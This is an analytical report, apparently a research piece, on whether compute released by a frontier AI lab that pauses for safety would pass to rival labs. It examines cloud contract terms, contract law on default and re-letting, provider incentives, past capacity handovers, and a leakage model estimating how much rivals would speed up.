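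According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or carry termination rights, but only $4.3 billion of that falls due by the end of September 2027. The conditions and termination rights therefore matter mostly for machines that will arrive later.

A lab has no control over capacity it hasn't contracted for. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated for about half of a 230-megawatt data centre in Narvik, Norway, but never reached a deal with the developer, Nscale. Microsoft took the capacity instead, and OpenAI began negotiating to use it through Microsoft. If a pausing lab stopped negotiating for future sites, their developers could also sell the capacity to others.

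### Does a safety pause excuse payment?

No public term of the CoreWeave agreement lets OpenAI stop paying if it pauses for safety. The closest is the force majeure clause, which protects a party when an event such as a war, a pandemic or a government restriction stops it from meeting its obligations. The event must be unforeseeable and beyond the party's control, and a voluntary pause is neither. The clause also doesn't excuse either side from making payments.

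A government-ordered pause would not necessarily free OpenAI from paying either. If the government banned OpenAI from training new models, CoreWeave could still supply the machines, and OpenAI would probably still have to pay for them. If the government instead stopped CoreWeave from supplying the machines, OpenAI would not owe fees for the missing service and could end the affected service order after 30 days.

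General contract law is unlikely to excuse a lab that chose to pause. Courts sometimes excuse a party when an unexpected event makes performance impracticable or destroys the purpose of the deal, but generally not when that party caused the event. For Anthropic's large cloud contracts, the only exception Mint and Infobae report is a serious breach.

### Subletting or passing on the contract

OpenAI can't rent out or resell any of CoreWeave's service unless CoreWeave agrees, but it may use the machines to serve its own customers. OpenAI could therefore probably let outside safety researchers use its models on the cluster without asking, though it would need permission to rent them the machines themselves.

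If CoreWeave agreed to a sublease, OpenAI would choose the tenant and collect the rent, while still owing CoreWeave the full price. CoreWeave could make its consent depend on who the tenant was or ask for part of the rent. It could also refuse, since the ban on reselling doesn't require CoreWeave's refusal to be reasonable. It might well do so if it hoped to sign the same tenant itself.

Assignment means handing the contract to someone else, who then uses the machines and pays CoreWeave directly. CoreWeave can't unreasonably withhold consent to an assignment, but it could probably turn down a small research institute that might not be able to pay. Under general contract law, OpenAI would remain liable if the new customer failed to pay, unless CoreWeave released OpenAI.

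OpenAI can assign its whole agreement with CoreWeave, without CoreWeave's consent, to a company in its own group or as part of a merger or the sale of substantially all its assets. A rival that bought a pausing lab could therefore take over its clusters, although CoreWeave redacted one sentence of this clause, and that sentence might limit such transfers.

### When the lab stops paying

A long pause could eventually leave a lab unable to pay. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must keep paying its providers. Rijo adds that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A pause that drove customers away could therefore reduce the lab's funding as well as its sales.

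The CoreWeave agreement sets out what would happen if OpenAI missed its payments:

1. **Warning.** OpenAI must tell CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay at any point in the next four months.
2. **Suspension.** After giving notice and waiting for a redacted period, CoreWeave can cut off the service. OpenAI owes no fees for the time it is cut off.
3. **Termination.** If OpenAI still hasn't paid by the end of another redacted period, CoreWeave can end the agreement.
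4. **Transition.** CoreWeave may have to keep providing the service for a while, on partly redacted conditions, and OpenAI must pay for it.
5. **Re-letting.** CoreWeave removes OpenAI's data and can then sell the machines or set them up for a new customer.

CoreWeave must reduce what OpenAI owes by any revenue from selling or transferring the machines. It must also use its "best efforts" to find takers, though it can refuse commercially unreasonable terms. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave isn't trying hard enough, the two chief executives must agree on what CoreWeave should do.

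The agreement leaves some doubt about whether rent from a new customer would reduce what OpenAI owes. It mentions setting up machines for a new customer separately from selling or transferring them, and promises a deduction only for revenue from "transfers or sales". OpenAI would argue that the new rent also counts, because the clause is meant to reduce its bill. That is probably the better reading, but a court in New York, whose law governs the agreement, might have to decide.

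None of these public terms lets OpenAI choose or veto the new tenant. After a default, OpenAI would benefit financially if CoreWeave rented the cluster to whoever paid most, even a competitor.

A bankrupt lab would lose even more control. American bankruptcy law often allows the person managing the bankrupt company's property to assign a contract even if the contract forbids it. The lab's creditors would want the highest price for a valuable cluster contract, whatever the buyer planned to do with the chips.

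### When the law gives providers a reason to re-let

The law treats a payment due under a contract still in force differently from compensation for ending one. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), a federal appeals court explained that the buyer in a take-or-pay gas contract can perform it either by taking the gas and paying for it or by paying without taking it. By the same reasoning, a lab that pays for idle chips is performing its contract.

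If the lab falls behind on its payments, the provider can claim the unpaid fees as a debt. The provider has to show that it kept the machines available and that the payment was due, but it usually doesn't have to show that it looked for another customer. It also couldn't rent a dedicated cluster to someone else without breaking its promise to the lab.

Once the provider ends the contract, its claim for the remaining years is usually for damages, unless the contract fixes the sum. Under section 350 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, an injured party cannot recover losses it could have avoided "without undue risk, burden or humiliation". If the provider makes a reasonable effort to find a new tenant and fails, it can still recover its loss.

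Under section 350, a provider that leaves the cluster empty, or uses it for its own models, can't charge the lab for rent it could reasonably have earned by re-letting it. Lawyers often call this a duty to mitigate, but the section doesn't require the provider to re-let. The best-efforts clause in the CoreWeave agreement is stricter, because it requires the provider to look for a taker.

Providers with spare machines may have a larger claim against the lab. Suppose a provider has two identical clusters, one rented to the pausing lab and one empty. If the lab defaults and a new customer takes its cluster, the new rent doesn't make up for the loss, because the provider could have put that customer in the empty cluster and collected rent from both.

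Lawyers call a business that could have supplied both the original customer and the replacement a lost-volume seller. In *Neri v. Retail Marine* (1972), New York's highest court awarded a boat dealer its lost profit after a buyer backed out, even though the dealer had resold the boat at the same price, because it could have supplied boats to both buyers. That case concerned a sale of goods, and a court might treat cloud services differently. The lost-volume argument is also weak when chips are scarce, because a provider with no spare machines could not have served both customers. A contract that requires the provider to deduct the new revenue from what the first customer owes, as CoreWeave's does in at least some cases, may rule out the argument.

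Leased buildings can follow a different rule. In *Holy Properties v. Kenneth Cole* (1995), the same New York court held that a commercial landlord need not look for a new tenant when the old one leaves. A lab that abandoned a data-centre lease under New York law might owe the full rent even if its landlord made no effort to fill the building. The landlord would have less legal reason to re-let quickly, although it might still want the extra income.

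A provider may also be slower to re-let capacity if another company has agreed to pay for what it can't sell. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a $6.3 billion arrangement that requires Nvidia to pay for capacity CoreWeave can't sell to its own customers, through April 2032. If the arrangement covered a pausing lab's old cluster, CoreWeave would lose less money while the cluster sat empty than it would without the arrangement.

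The provider faces the most legal pressure to re-let after the lab defaults, if it has no spare machines and wants to recover its loss from the lab. It faces almost none while the lab keeps paying for a dedicated cluster. Under a general spending commitment, the provider has a financial reason to re-let even without legal pressure, because new rent is extra income.

### A five-year contract that ends after two

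Suppose a lab rents a cluster for five years at $100 million a month and stops needing it after two years. The remaining 36 months of rent come to $3.6 billion. A new customer will pay 80 percent of the old price, or $80 million a month. The figures below leave out running costs, interest and legal fees, and assume that the new customer moves in as soon as the cluster is free.

| What happens | Lab's net cost | New customer pays | Provider receives |
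|---|---|---|---|
| The lab pays and leaves the cluster idle | $3.6 billion | Nothing | $3.6 billion |
| The lab sublets it | $0.72 billion | $2.88 billion, to the lab | $3.6 billion |
| The lab defaults, and the provider deducts the new rent | $0.72 billion | $2.88 billion | $3.6 billion |
| The lab leaves on 90 days' notice | $0.3 billion | $2.64 billion | $2.94 billion |
| The lab has a spending commitment and never makes up the shortfall | $3.6 billion | $2.88 billion | $6.48 billion |

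If the lab defaults, the provider's total income stays the same as long as the lab can pay the remaining $720 million. But finding a new customer might take time, and if the cluster stood empty for six months, the new rent would total only $2.4 billion and the lab would owe $1.2 billion. A lost-volume seller could claim up to the full $3.6 billion from the lab, less any costs it saved, and also keep the new rent.

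If the lab exits on 90 days' notice, the provider bears most of the loss. The lab pays for only three more months, so the provider receives $660 million less than it would have under the original contract.

The result changes if prices have risen. If the new customer in the example paid 120 percent of the old price, the provider would collect $4.32 billion, or $720 million more than the lab owed. The provider would then release the lab without charging a fee, and might pay it to leave.

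Even at 80 percent, both sides have a financial reason to agree on an early exit. The provider would accept any fee above $720 million, because the fee and the new rent together would exceed the $3.6 billion it was due. The lab would save money if the fee were below $3.6 billion. A lab that keeps the cluster idle to keep it from competitors could be giving up as much as $2.88 billion.

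## Would providers rent it to competing labs?

Most providers would probably rent the capacity to a competing lab if it offered the best price. SpaceX already rents chips to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its Grok models, and providers with heavy debts can't easily leave a large cluster unused. Google might keep returned chips for its own models, but they would still be going to a rival lab.

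No provider is known to have faced this choice because of a safety pause. The closest evidence comes from cases where companies gave up capacity for commercial reasons.

### Capacity that has already changed hands

In May 2026, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, to Anthropic. xAI, which SpaceX had bought that February, had built the site to develop Grok. Internal documents seen by the New York Times indicate that xAI used less than half of Colossus in 2025, according to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*.

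The site also had technical problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX tried to connect it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, but data took too long to travel between them. Ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip types made the problems worse.

Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. By mid-June, the deal covered about 325,000 chips at both Colossus sites, according to Cape Fear Advisors, up from the roughly 220,000 Anthropic announced on 6 May. The deal is the clearest example of a developer's spare chips going to a rival, although SpaceX owned the chips and chose the tenant itself.

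SpaceX signed a second large deal on 5 June, to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google. The full fee is $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. The New York Times puts the payment at about $800 million, but the $920 million figure comes from SpaceX's own filing, as IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) points out.

Google probably got new chips rather than chips that another customer had given up. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, notes that SpaceX charged a reduced fee through September and had until the end of that month to deliver. A company with 110,000 idle chips would have charged the full fee immediately. So although the deal shows that SpaceX will supply a competitor, it provides little evidence of how quickly a cluster can be moved from one customer to another.

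OpenAI has turned down two sites that Microsoft then took. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2 after their financing talks failed. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) gives another reason: the expansion would not have power for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling Rubin chips, a newer generation than the Blackwell chips planned for the site.

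Other companies still wanted the site. According to ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI передумали расширять флагманский ИИ ЦОД Stargate в Техасе*, Nvidia reportedly paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit to keep out chips from its competitor AMD, and then talked to Meta about taking the space. Microsoft eventually agreed to lease the roughly 700-megawatt site, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*.

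Stargate Norway, the site that Microsoft took in April, shows how a lab can regain capacity it gave up. Exame reports that Microsoft's expansion there includes more than 30,000 Rubin chips. OpenAI said that using the site through Microsoft would suit its costs and existing contracts better than renting directly from Nscale. It had already promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. If OpenAI uses the chips through Microsoft, its rivals gain nothing from its decision not to sign with Nscale.

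In 2025, Microsoft cancelled US data centre leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" and let agreements for more than a gigawatt expire, according to analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). The bank linked this to OpenAI's shift towards Oracle and other providers, and judged the overall effect on demand for leased data centres "net neutral".

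It is unclear who took the sites. Microsoft had never firmly committed to many of them. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, explain that the 2 gigawatts of reported "cancellations" were non-binding letters of intent, and that Microsoft kept about 5 gigawatts of binding leases. If TD Cowen was right, much of the demand followed OpenAI to its new providers.

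The closest case to a lab handing back rented chips is still unfolding. In late November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, an older type of Nvidia chip. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reported that SpaceX was already looking for a new tenant to start in early 2027. SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour per chip, or roughly $180 million a month for the whole cluster.

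None of the companies immediately commented on that report. A week earlier, Musk had said Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. Both claims could be true, since a growing lab might want to replace old chips with new ones.

| Capacity | Who gave it up | Who took it | Delay | Was the taker a rival lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's dropped leases, 2025 | Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
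| Colossus 1, May 2026 | SpaceX's AI unit | Anthropic | Up to two months at a reduced fee | Yes |
| Abilene expansion, March 2026 | Oracle and OpenAI | Microsoft | New tenant signed before the site was due to have power | Partly, since Microsoft develops models but also supplies OpenAI |
| Stargate Norway, April 2026 | OpenAI, which never signed | Microsoft | None reported | Partly, and OpenAI may still use the site |
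| SpaceX chips for Google, June 2026 | Probably nobody, as the chips were new | Google | About four months from signing to the full fee | Yes |
| 50,000 H200s, early 2027 | Anthropic, reportedly | No tenant reported yet | SpaceX began looking before the chips were free | Unclear |

A provider would have the same financial reasons to rent out capacity again after a safety pause. It might also find the capacity easier to rent out, because companies that give up chips for commercial reasons tend to give up the ones they like least. Colossus 1 had network problems, the Abilene expansion would have opened with chips a generation behind, and the H200s are ageing. A lab that paused for safety could instead release clusters it had just been using to train its best models.

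The amount of capacity would make it harder to rent out. SpaceX has to find a tenant for 50,000 chips, but a frontier lab that stopped all capabilities research could release several times as many at once. Contracts would also delay a new rental. Nscale could sell to Microsoft immediately because OpenAI had signed nothing in Norway, but a pausing lab and its provider would first have to settle who owed what.

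### What each provider stands to gain

CoreWeave would probably be under the most pressure to find a new tenant. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded about 18 percent in late November, which means investors saw a serious risk of default. CoreWeave has no frontier models of its own to protect, so it has little reason to prefer one lab over another.

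But the provider would need a tenant whose promise to pay would satisfy its lenders. Waters, citing Bloomberg, describes a planned $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave that relies on a contract with Meta. If OpenAI paused and gave up its CoreWeave machines, Meta, a rival lab, would therefore be an obvious company for CoreWeave to call.

Oracle is in a similar position on a larger scale. It reportedly carries more than $100 billion of debt to fund its commitments to OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware reports that it spends more cash than its business brings in. It has agreed to supply OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts, and ServerNews reports that OpenAI planned to spend up to $300 billion with Oracle.

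Few customers could replace OpenAI at that size. One of them, Microsoft, recently decided not to renew a deal with Oracle, according to a CNBC report that Waters cites. Most of the remaining candidates are other frontier developers. Oracle could instead divide the capacity among many smaller customers, but this would take longer and probably bring in less money.

Microsoft has more freedom because it could use returned chips itself. It sells computing to a wide range of businesses, develops its own models, and was still adding capacity in 2026. It also owns shares in OpenAI, as Cape Fear Advisors note, and would lose money if a pause damaged the company. That gives Microsoft a reason to let OpenAI postpone payments or keep some machines for a restart.

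But Microsoft also has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. It has promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If OpenAI released capacity, Anthropic could presumably rent some of it by expanding its existing Azure contract. Microsoft would probably divide the chips among its ordinary cloud customers, its own models and Anthropic, according to what each would pay.

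Amazon might accept some lost rent to help Anthropic recover from a pause, because its Anthropic shares matter more to it. It invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and may invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain milestones. In one quarter, Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion, mainly from its Anthropic stock. A pause that drove away Anthropic's customers could wipe out gains of that size.

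Amazon would be less patient in a long pause, when it might collect rent from new customers on top of Anthropic's shortfall payments. It could also use the chips for its own models. Its shares in Anthropic make it more willing to wait, but they don't give it a reason to keep the chips from Anthropic's competitors forever.

Google is the provider most likely to use returned chips itself. It rents Anthropic the same kind of chips that it uses for its own Gemini models, so it could use them with little conversion. It also seems to need more computing capacity. It already rents some from SpaceX and has expressed interest in renting more, according to Musk's comments in Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*.

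Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns a large stake in Anthropic, which might make Google more flexible about Anthropic's payments. Even with that stake, Google would be very unlikely to leave useful chips idle while paying SpaceX for others. If Anthropic paused and released its Google capacity, Google would most likely use much of it for its own models and products.

SpaceX has gone furthest in renting to competitors. TechRadar reports that leasing computing capacity now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. In August, Musk renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and he has reportedly told engineers that revenue per chip matters more than scores on AI benchmarks.

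One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). If Anthropic paused and left, SpaceX would urgently need to replace that income. Google already has a contract and wants more capacity, so SpaceX would probably approach it first.

In late May, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic contracts publicly. SpaceX replied on 1 June that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or could go to its own models, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX had a reason to make this sound easy, because it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic. It also hopes to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027, so it might have to find uses for Anthropic's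 old clusters and many new ones at the same time.

### When the provider is also a competitor

A company that supplies its own competitors can sometimes profit by refusing to serve them or by serving them badly, which economists call vertical foreclosure. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this for a company that sells access to its AI models and also runs its own application on them. The paper covers access to finished models, not rented chips, but a provider with its own lab faces a similar trade-off.

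In the model, the quality of a firm's application depends partly on the access it gets from the supplier and partly on its own work:

$$Q_i = \alpha q_i + (1-\alpha)e_i,$$

where $Q_i$ is the quality of firm $i$'s application, $q_i$ is the quality of its access (such as speed and reliability), $e_i$ is the firm's own effort, and $\alpha$ is the weight on access. The supplier first sets its fee and decides how good each firm's access will be. Competing firms then decide whether to enter the market, and customers choose among the applications.

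Worse access hurts competitors twice. It lowers the quality of their applications directly, and it also makes further work on those applications less worthwhile. But it may drive them out of the market, and then the supplier loses their fees. The supplier gives competitors worse access than it gives itself when

$$\alpha\, m_U s_U\left[(1-s_U)+s\right] > \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}.$$

The left side is what the supplier gains by winning customers for its own application, where $m_U$ is its profit per customer, $s_U$ is its market share and $s$ is the share of each competitor. The right side is the access revenue the supplier puts at risk, which depends on the fee $p$, the chance $\rho$ that a competitor enters, how strongly entry responds to the quality of access ($\eta$), and the quality $q$ that competitors receive.

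Suppose each competitor has 20 percent of the market. A supplier with 40 percent would gain more than five times as much from worsening their access as a supplier with 5 percent, if profit per customer and the weight on access were the same for both. A high fee reduces the incentive to worsen access, because the supplier has more to lose.

SpaceX fits the case of a supplier with a weak product and a very high fee. Grok has struggled against its competitors, while Anthropic's contracts will bring in billions of dollars a month, so SpaceX would gain little by turning rivals away. Google has much more to gain from protecting Gemini. Besanson's rough calibration places Google and OpenAI where conditions most favour foreclosure, though Besanson presents this as a comparison of risks, not a measurement.

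The condition is less useful for rented chips because the model assumes a single supplier, while a lab that Google turned away could try Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave or SpaceX. Besanson notes that a supplier has less reason to shut out competitors when customers can easily switch. By refusing, Google would lose the rent and might do the competing lab very little harm.

If a provider refused to rent the capacity to competing labs, that would not necessarily protect the pausing lab, because a provider that used the capacity for its own models would itself be the rival that gained.

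### What could slow a handover

The type of chip can limit who takes over a cluster. Anthropic mainly uses Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs among Anthropic's agreements, much of it for later delivery.

To move its training software from one type of chip to another, a lab has to rewrite the parts that depend on the chip, then test whether the model trains correctly and at a reasonable speed. A lab that had never used Trainium might need months before a large Trainium cluster was worth renting. Anthropic already uses all three types, so it could take over almost any cluster that a rival gave up.

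OpenAI's capacity would be easier for rival labs to use than Anthropic's. OpenAI relies heavily on Nvidia chips, which most labs already know how to program. If Anthropic paused, its SpaceX clusters would suit almost any rival and its TPUs would suit Google, but Amazon would have a harder time finding another lab for its Trainium machines.

A rival might also turn down a paused lab's older clusters, especially if it expected newer chips soon. OpenAI, for instance, didn't want to commit to Blackwell chips in Abilene that would be a generation behind by the time the site had power. SpaceX's asking price for the H200s was about 23 percent below the $6.53 an hour that the pricing firm Ornn reported, which suggests that even a willing renter would want a discount.

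Large clusters are valuable because fast connections let thousands of chips work on one model. Musk says rents are rising for large, connected clusters and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips. A provider would therefore lose money by splitting a big training cluster among many small customers, so it would prefer one large tenant. That tenant would quite likely be a rival lab, since few other companies can use so many chips at once.

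However, a rival might not be able to combine the cluster with its own. SpaceX struggled to link campuses more than 10 miles apart even though it controlled all of them, and a new tenant's existing machines might be on the other side of the country. The tenant could still use the new cluster for separate experiments or inference and keep its main training run where it was.

Security also takes some time. The provider has to erase the old lab's data, and the new tenant has to protect its own models. After the break-ins of summer 2026, labs will probably inspect a second-hand cluster more carefully before connecting it to anything important. But neither side needs to build anything, so security is unlikely to add as much delay as a new power supply or a new type of chip.

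SpaceX described Anthropic's capacity to the SEC as easy to redeploy but gave no timetable. Its contracts are a better guide to how long redeployment might take. Anthropic's initial ramp-up at Colossus took up to two months, and SpaceX allowed itself almost four months to deliver chips to Google. A site without power can take a year or more.

A running Nvidia cluster could therefore plausibly change hands within about three months after a lab releases it. The provider can save time by finding the next tenant before the current one leaves, as SpaceX reportedly did with the H200s. A handover would take longer than a pause of a few weeks but would finish well within a year-long one.

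### How badly do rivals want more?

In spring 2026, rival labs would have rented almost any computing capacity they could get. Demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork surprised Anthropic, which scrambled to sign deals with SpaceX, Google and others, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. SpaceX mentioned a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity" in its letter to the SEC. Anthropic even rented Colossus 1, which SpaceX had found difficult to use.

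By early December, some AI start-ups had rented more computing capacity than they needed and were trying to rent it out, brokers told The Information (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). One well-known start-up was reselling capacity even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. Another broker expected more companies to rent out their clusters between training runs. Prices for multi-year rentals had fallen sharply.

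The prospect of new export rules added to the supply. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that in November, data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their capacity to US buyers. A planned global crackdown on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms had not yet taken effect. Providers that expect to lose a customer evidently look for another quickly, even on a different continent.

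Sen reports that SpaceX also cut what it asked smaller customers to pay for a Blackwell chip, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what Anthropic and Google paid. A month earlier, Musk had told investors that every large cloud company was pressing SpaceX for more capacity.

Demand was still high. World Journal, citing TechCrunch, reported that several price indices stayed fairly stable, which suggests that some companies had too many chips while others had too few. These indices mostly cover smaller cloud companies, so they could miss a change at Amazon or Microsoft. On the Liquid Compute index, renting a B300, a recent Nvidia chip, cost $7.19 an hour in November, 7 percent less than at the end of October but 58 percent more than a year earlier.

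Frontier labs would also have to compete with other buyers. Some start-ups that rent computing capacity from cloud companies and resell it are finding it harder to get enough, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. These start-ups could use parts of a paused lab's capacity, especially older chips and smaller clusters that a frontier lab didn't want.

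The leakage rate is higher when chips are scarce. In a shortage, a rival that rents a paused lab's cluster gets chips it couldn't have found elsewhere, so nearly the whole cluster adds to the capacity it would otherwise have had. In a surplus, the rival would mostly rent that cluster in place of another, so it would gain little extra capacity.

In December 2026, the surplus seemed to consist mainly of smaller clusters and older chips. A pausing frontier lab would release many large, modern clusters, and Musk's account suggests that these were still scarce. He rents out such clusters, so he has an incentive to make them sound scarce, but the stable price indices and Google's interest in more capacity also suggest that they were.

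A rival would also need enough money to rent the clusters. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had struggled with its latest funding round even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. If Anthropic paused, OpenAI might want Anthropic's clusters but be unable to afford many of them. Anthropic has cash from its share sale, so it could more easily take over clusters that OpenAI gave up. Google and Meta could probably afford either lab's clusters.

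Rivals may become less eager to rent a paused lab's computing capacity as providers finish more data centres. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects a surplus of capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, and looks forward to renting it cheaply. If he is right, rivals would gain less additional capacity from a lab that paused in 2028 than from one that paused during the 2026 shortage.

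## How much faster would rivals move?

The extra chips alone would probably speed rivals up by roughly 5 to 15 percent. In a simple example, their research goes about 12 percent faster, and a rival three months behind the pausing lab catches up about ten days sooner. The pause itself helps that rival far more than the extra chips do.

### How much of the released capacity reaches rivals

The idea of leakage comes from climate economics. When one country burns less coal and oil, the world price of both falls and other countries burn more, which offsets part of the first country's cut. Computing capacity can leak in the same way. When a pausing lab's chips come onto the market, rental prices fall and every other customer, including rival labs, rents a little more capacity.

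The size of the leak depends on six quantities:

- $Q_r$ and $Q_o$ are the capacity that rival labs and other customers already use.
- $e_r$ and $e_o$ are their price responses, meaning the percentage by which each group rents more when the price falls by 1 percent.
- $Q_s$ is the total supply, including what the pausing lab still uses.
- $h$ is the percentage by which providers cut supply when the price falls by 1 percent.

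Suppose the lab releases $R$ units and the price falls by a fraction $d$. Rivals then rent $e_r Q_r d$ more units, other customers rent $e_o Q_o d$ more, and providers supply $h Q_s d$ fewer. The market clears when these three changes add up to the released capacity:

$$R = (e_r Q_r + e_o Q_o + h Q_s)\,d.$$

Dividing the rivals' extra capacity by $R$ gives the leakage rate:

$$\ell = \frac{e_r Q_r}{e_r Q_r + e_o Q_o + h Q_s}.$$

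In a hypothetical market of 100 units, the pausing lab uses 20, releases 12, and keeps 8 for customers and safety research. Rivals and other customers use 40 units each, and both have a price response of 1. If supply is fixed, the price falls by about 15 percent and each group gains 6 units. If $h$ is 0.5, the price falls by about 9 percent, providers supply 4.6 fewer units, and rivals gain about 3.7. The formula is exact only for small changes, but an exact solution of the second case gives rivals almost the same gain, 3.8 units.

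| Case | Leakage rate | Rivals gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supply is fixed | 50% | 6 units |
| Providers build less ($h$ = 0.5) | 31% | 3.7 units |
| Supply is fixed, and rivals respond twice as strongly to price | 67% | 8 units |
| Supply is fixed, and rivals respond half as strongly | 33% | 4 units |
| Supply is fixed, and rivals use 70 units while others use 10 | 88% | 10.5 units |

Fixed supply is the better assumption for a pause of a few months. The chips already exist, running them costs much less than customers pay to rent them, and nobody can store unused computing time. Over several years, providers can order fewer chips, so $h$ should be larger. But if chip factories still couldn't fill every order after the price fell, providers would keep buying all they could get, and $h$ would stay close to zero.

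The price responses are guesses. Gan's figure of slightly more than one, from the work on safety research, describes customers who pay to use language models, and labs renting chips may behave differently. A rival with plenty of cash and a backlog of experiments might respond more strongly, while one struggling to raise money would respond less.

The last row of the table is closest to the market for large, connected clusters, which few companies other than frontier labs can use. The leakage rate in that market could be well above half. Leakage could also be higher in a shortage if providers ration capacity instead of raising prices. The provider then picks the next tenant, and one rival may take an entire site, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. In a glut, a provider may leave some chips idle rather than accept a lower rent, which has the same effect as a large $h$ and keeps leakage low.

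### From extra chips to extra speed

A lab that doubles its research computing doesn't double its speed. It has probably run its most promising experiments already, and some work has to wait for people or for earlier results. Gan's square-root rule for the pace of research reflects this. More generally,

$$\frac{\text{new pace}}{\text{old pace}} = \left(\frac{\text{new research computing}}{\text{old research computing}}\right)^{\varepsilon},$$

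where the exponent $\varepsilon$ is 1/2 in Gan's models.

Suppose rivals use 24 of their 40 units for research and add all 6 new units to that work. Their research computing rises by 25 percent and their pace by about 12 percent. A rival three months behind a leader that has stopped would need about 81 days to catch up instead of 91.

Rivals would more likely use some of the new chips to serve customers. If they kept their old split, 60 percent of the new capacity, or 3.6 units, would go to research. They would then move about 7 percent faster and save six days. If providers also built less, as in the second row of the table above, rivals would move only 4 to 5 percent faster and save about four days.

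| Exponent | All 6 units go to research | 3.6 units go to research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% faster, 5 days saved | 4% faster, 3 days saved |
| 0.5 | 12% faster, 10 days saved | 7% faster, 6 days saved |
| 0.75 | 18% faster, 14 days saved | 11% faster, 9 days saved |
| 1 | 25% faster, 18 days saved | 15% faster, 12 days saved |

The evidence for an exponent of 1/2 is thin. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) lists it as an assumption and doesn't estimate it from data. Gan's other papers on pacing AI use the same value, so they add no independent support.

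Other work supports the general relationship between computing and progress, but not the specific exponent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most of AI labs' computing spending goes to experiments, and concludes that computing is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. That makes an exponent near zero unlikely. The newsletter ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing the last one took, so a lab that gave up a large share of its computing would lose less ground than one might expect. By the same logic, a rival that received that computing would also gain less than one might expect.

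The ChinaTalk article also allows a rough check. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing capacity as Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. In the example, rivals' total capacity rises from 40 to 46 units, about a fifth of a doubling, which would be worth about 20 days. That is a lasting gain in position, so it isn't quite comparable with the ten days saved in a three-month chase, but both gains amount to weeks rather than months.

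The exponent could rise if AI systems did most of the research, because extra chips would then also run more AI researchers. Even with an exponent of 1, the rival in the example saves less than three weeks.

One rival could gain more than the average. If two equal rivals each had 12 units of research computing and one took all 6 new units, that rival would move about 22 percent faster and close the three-month gap about 17 days sooner. For someone worried about the most reckless lab, which rival gets the chips could matter more than how many chips rivals get in total.

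The advantage would also fade. If computing doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the rivals' 24 units of research computing would grow to 96 within a year, and the same 6 units would add only about 3 percent to their pace. For rivals to keep the 12 percent gain, the pausing lab would also have to give up machines it had on order.

### What rivals gain because the leader stopped

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and pauses for a year, while its rival works at a constant pace. Even without new chips, the rival catches up after three months and ends the year nine months ahead. If released chips make the rival 12 percent faster, it ends the year about 10.4 months ahead.

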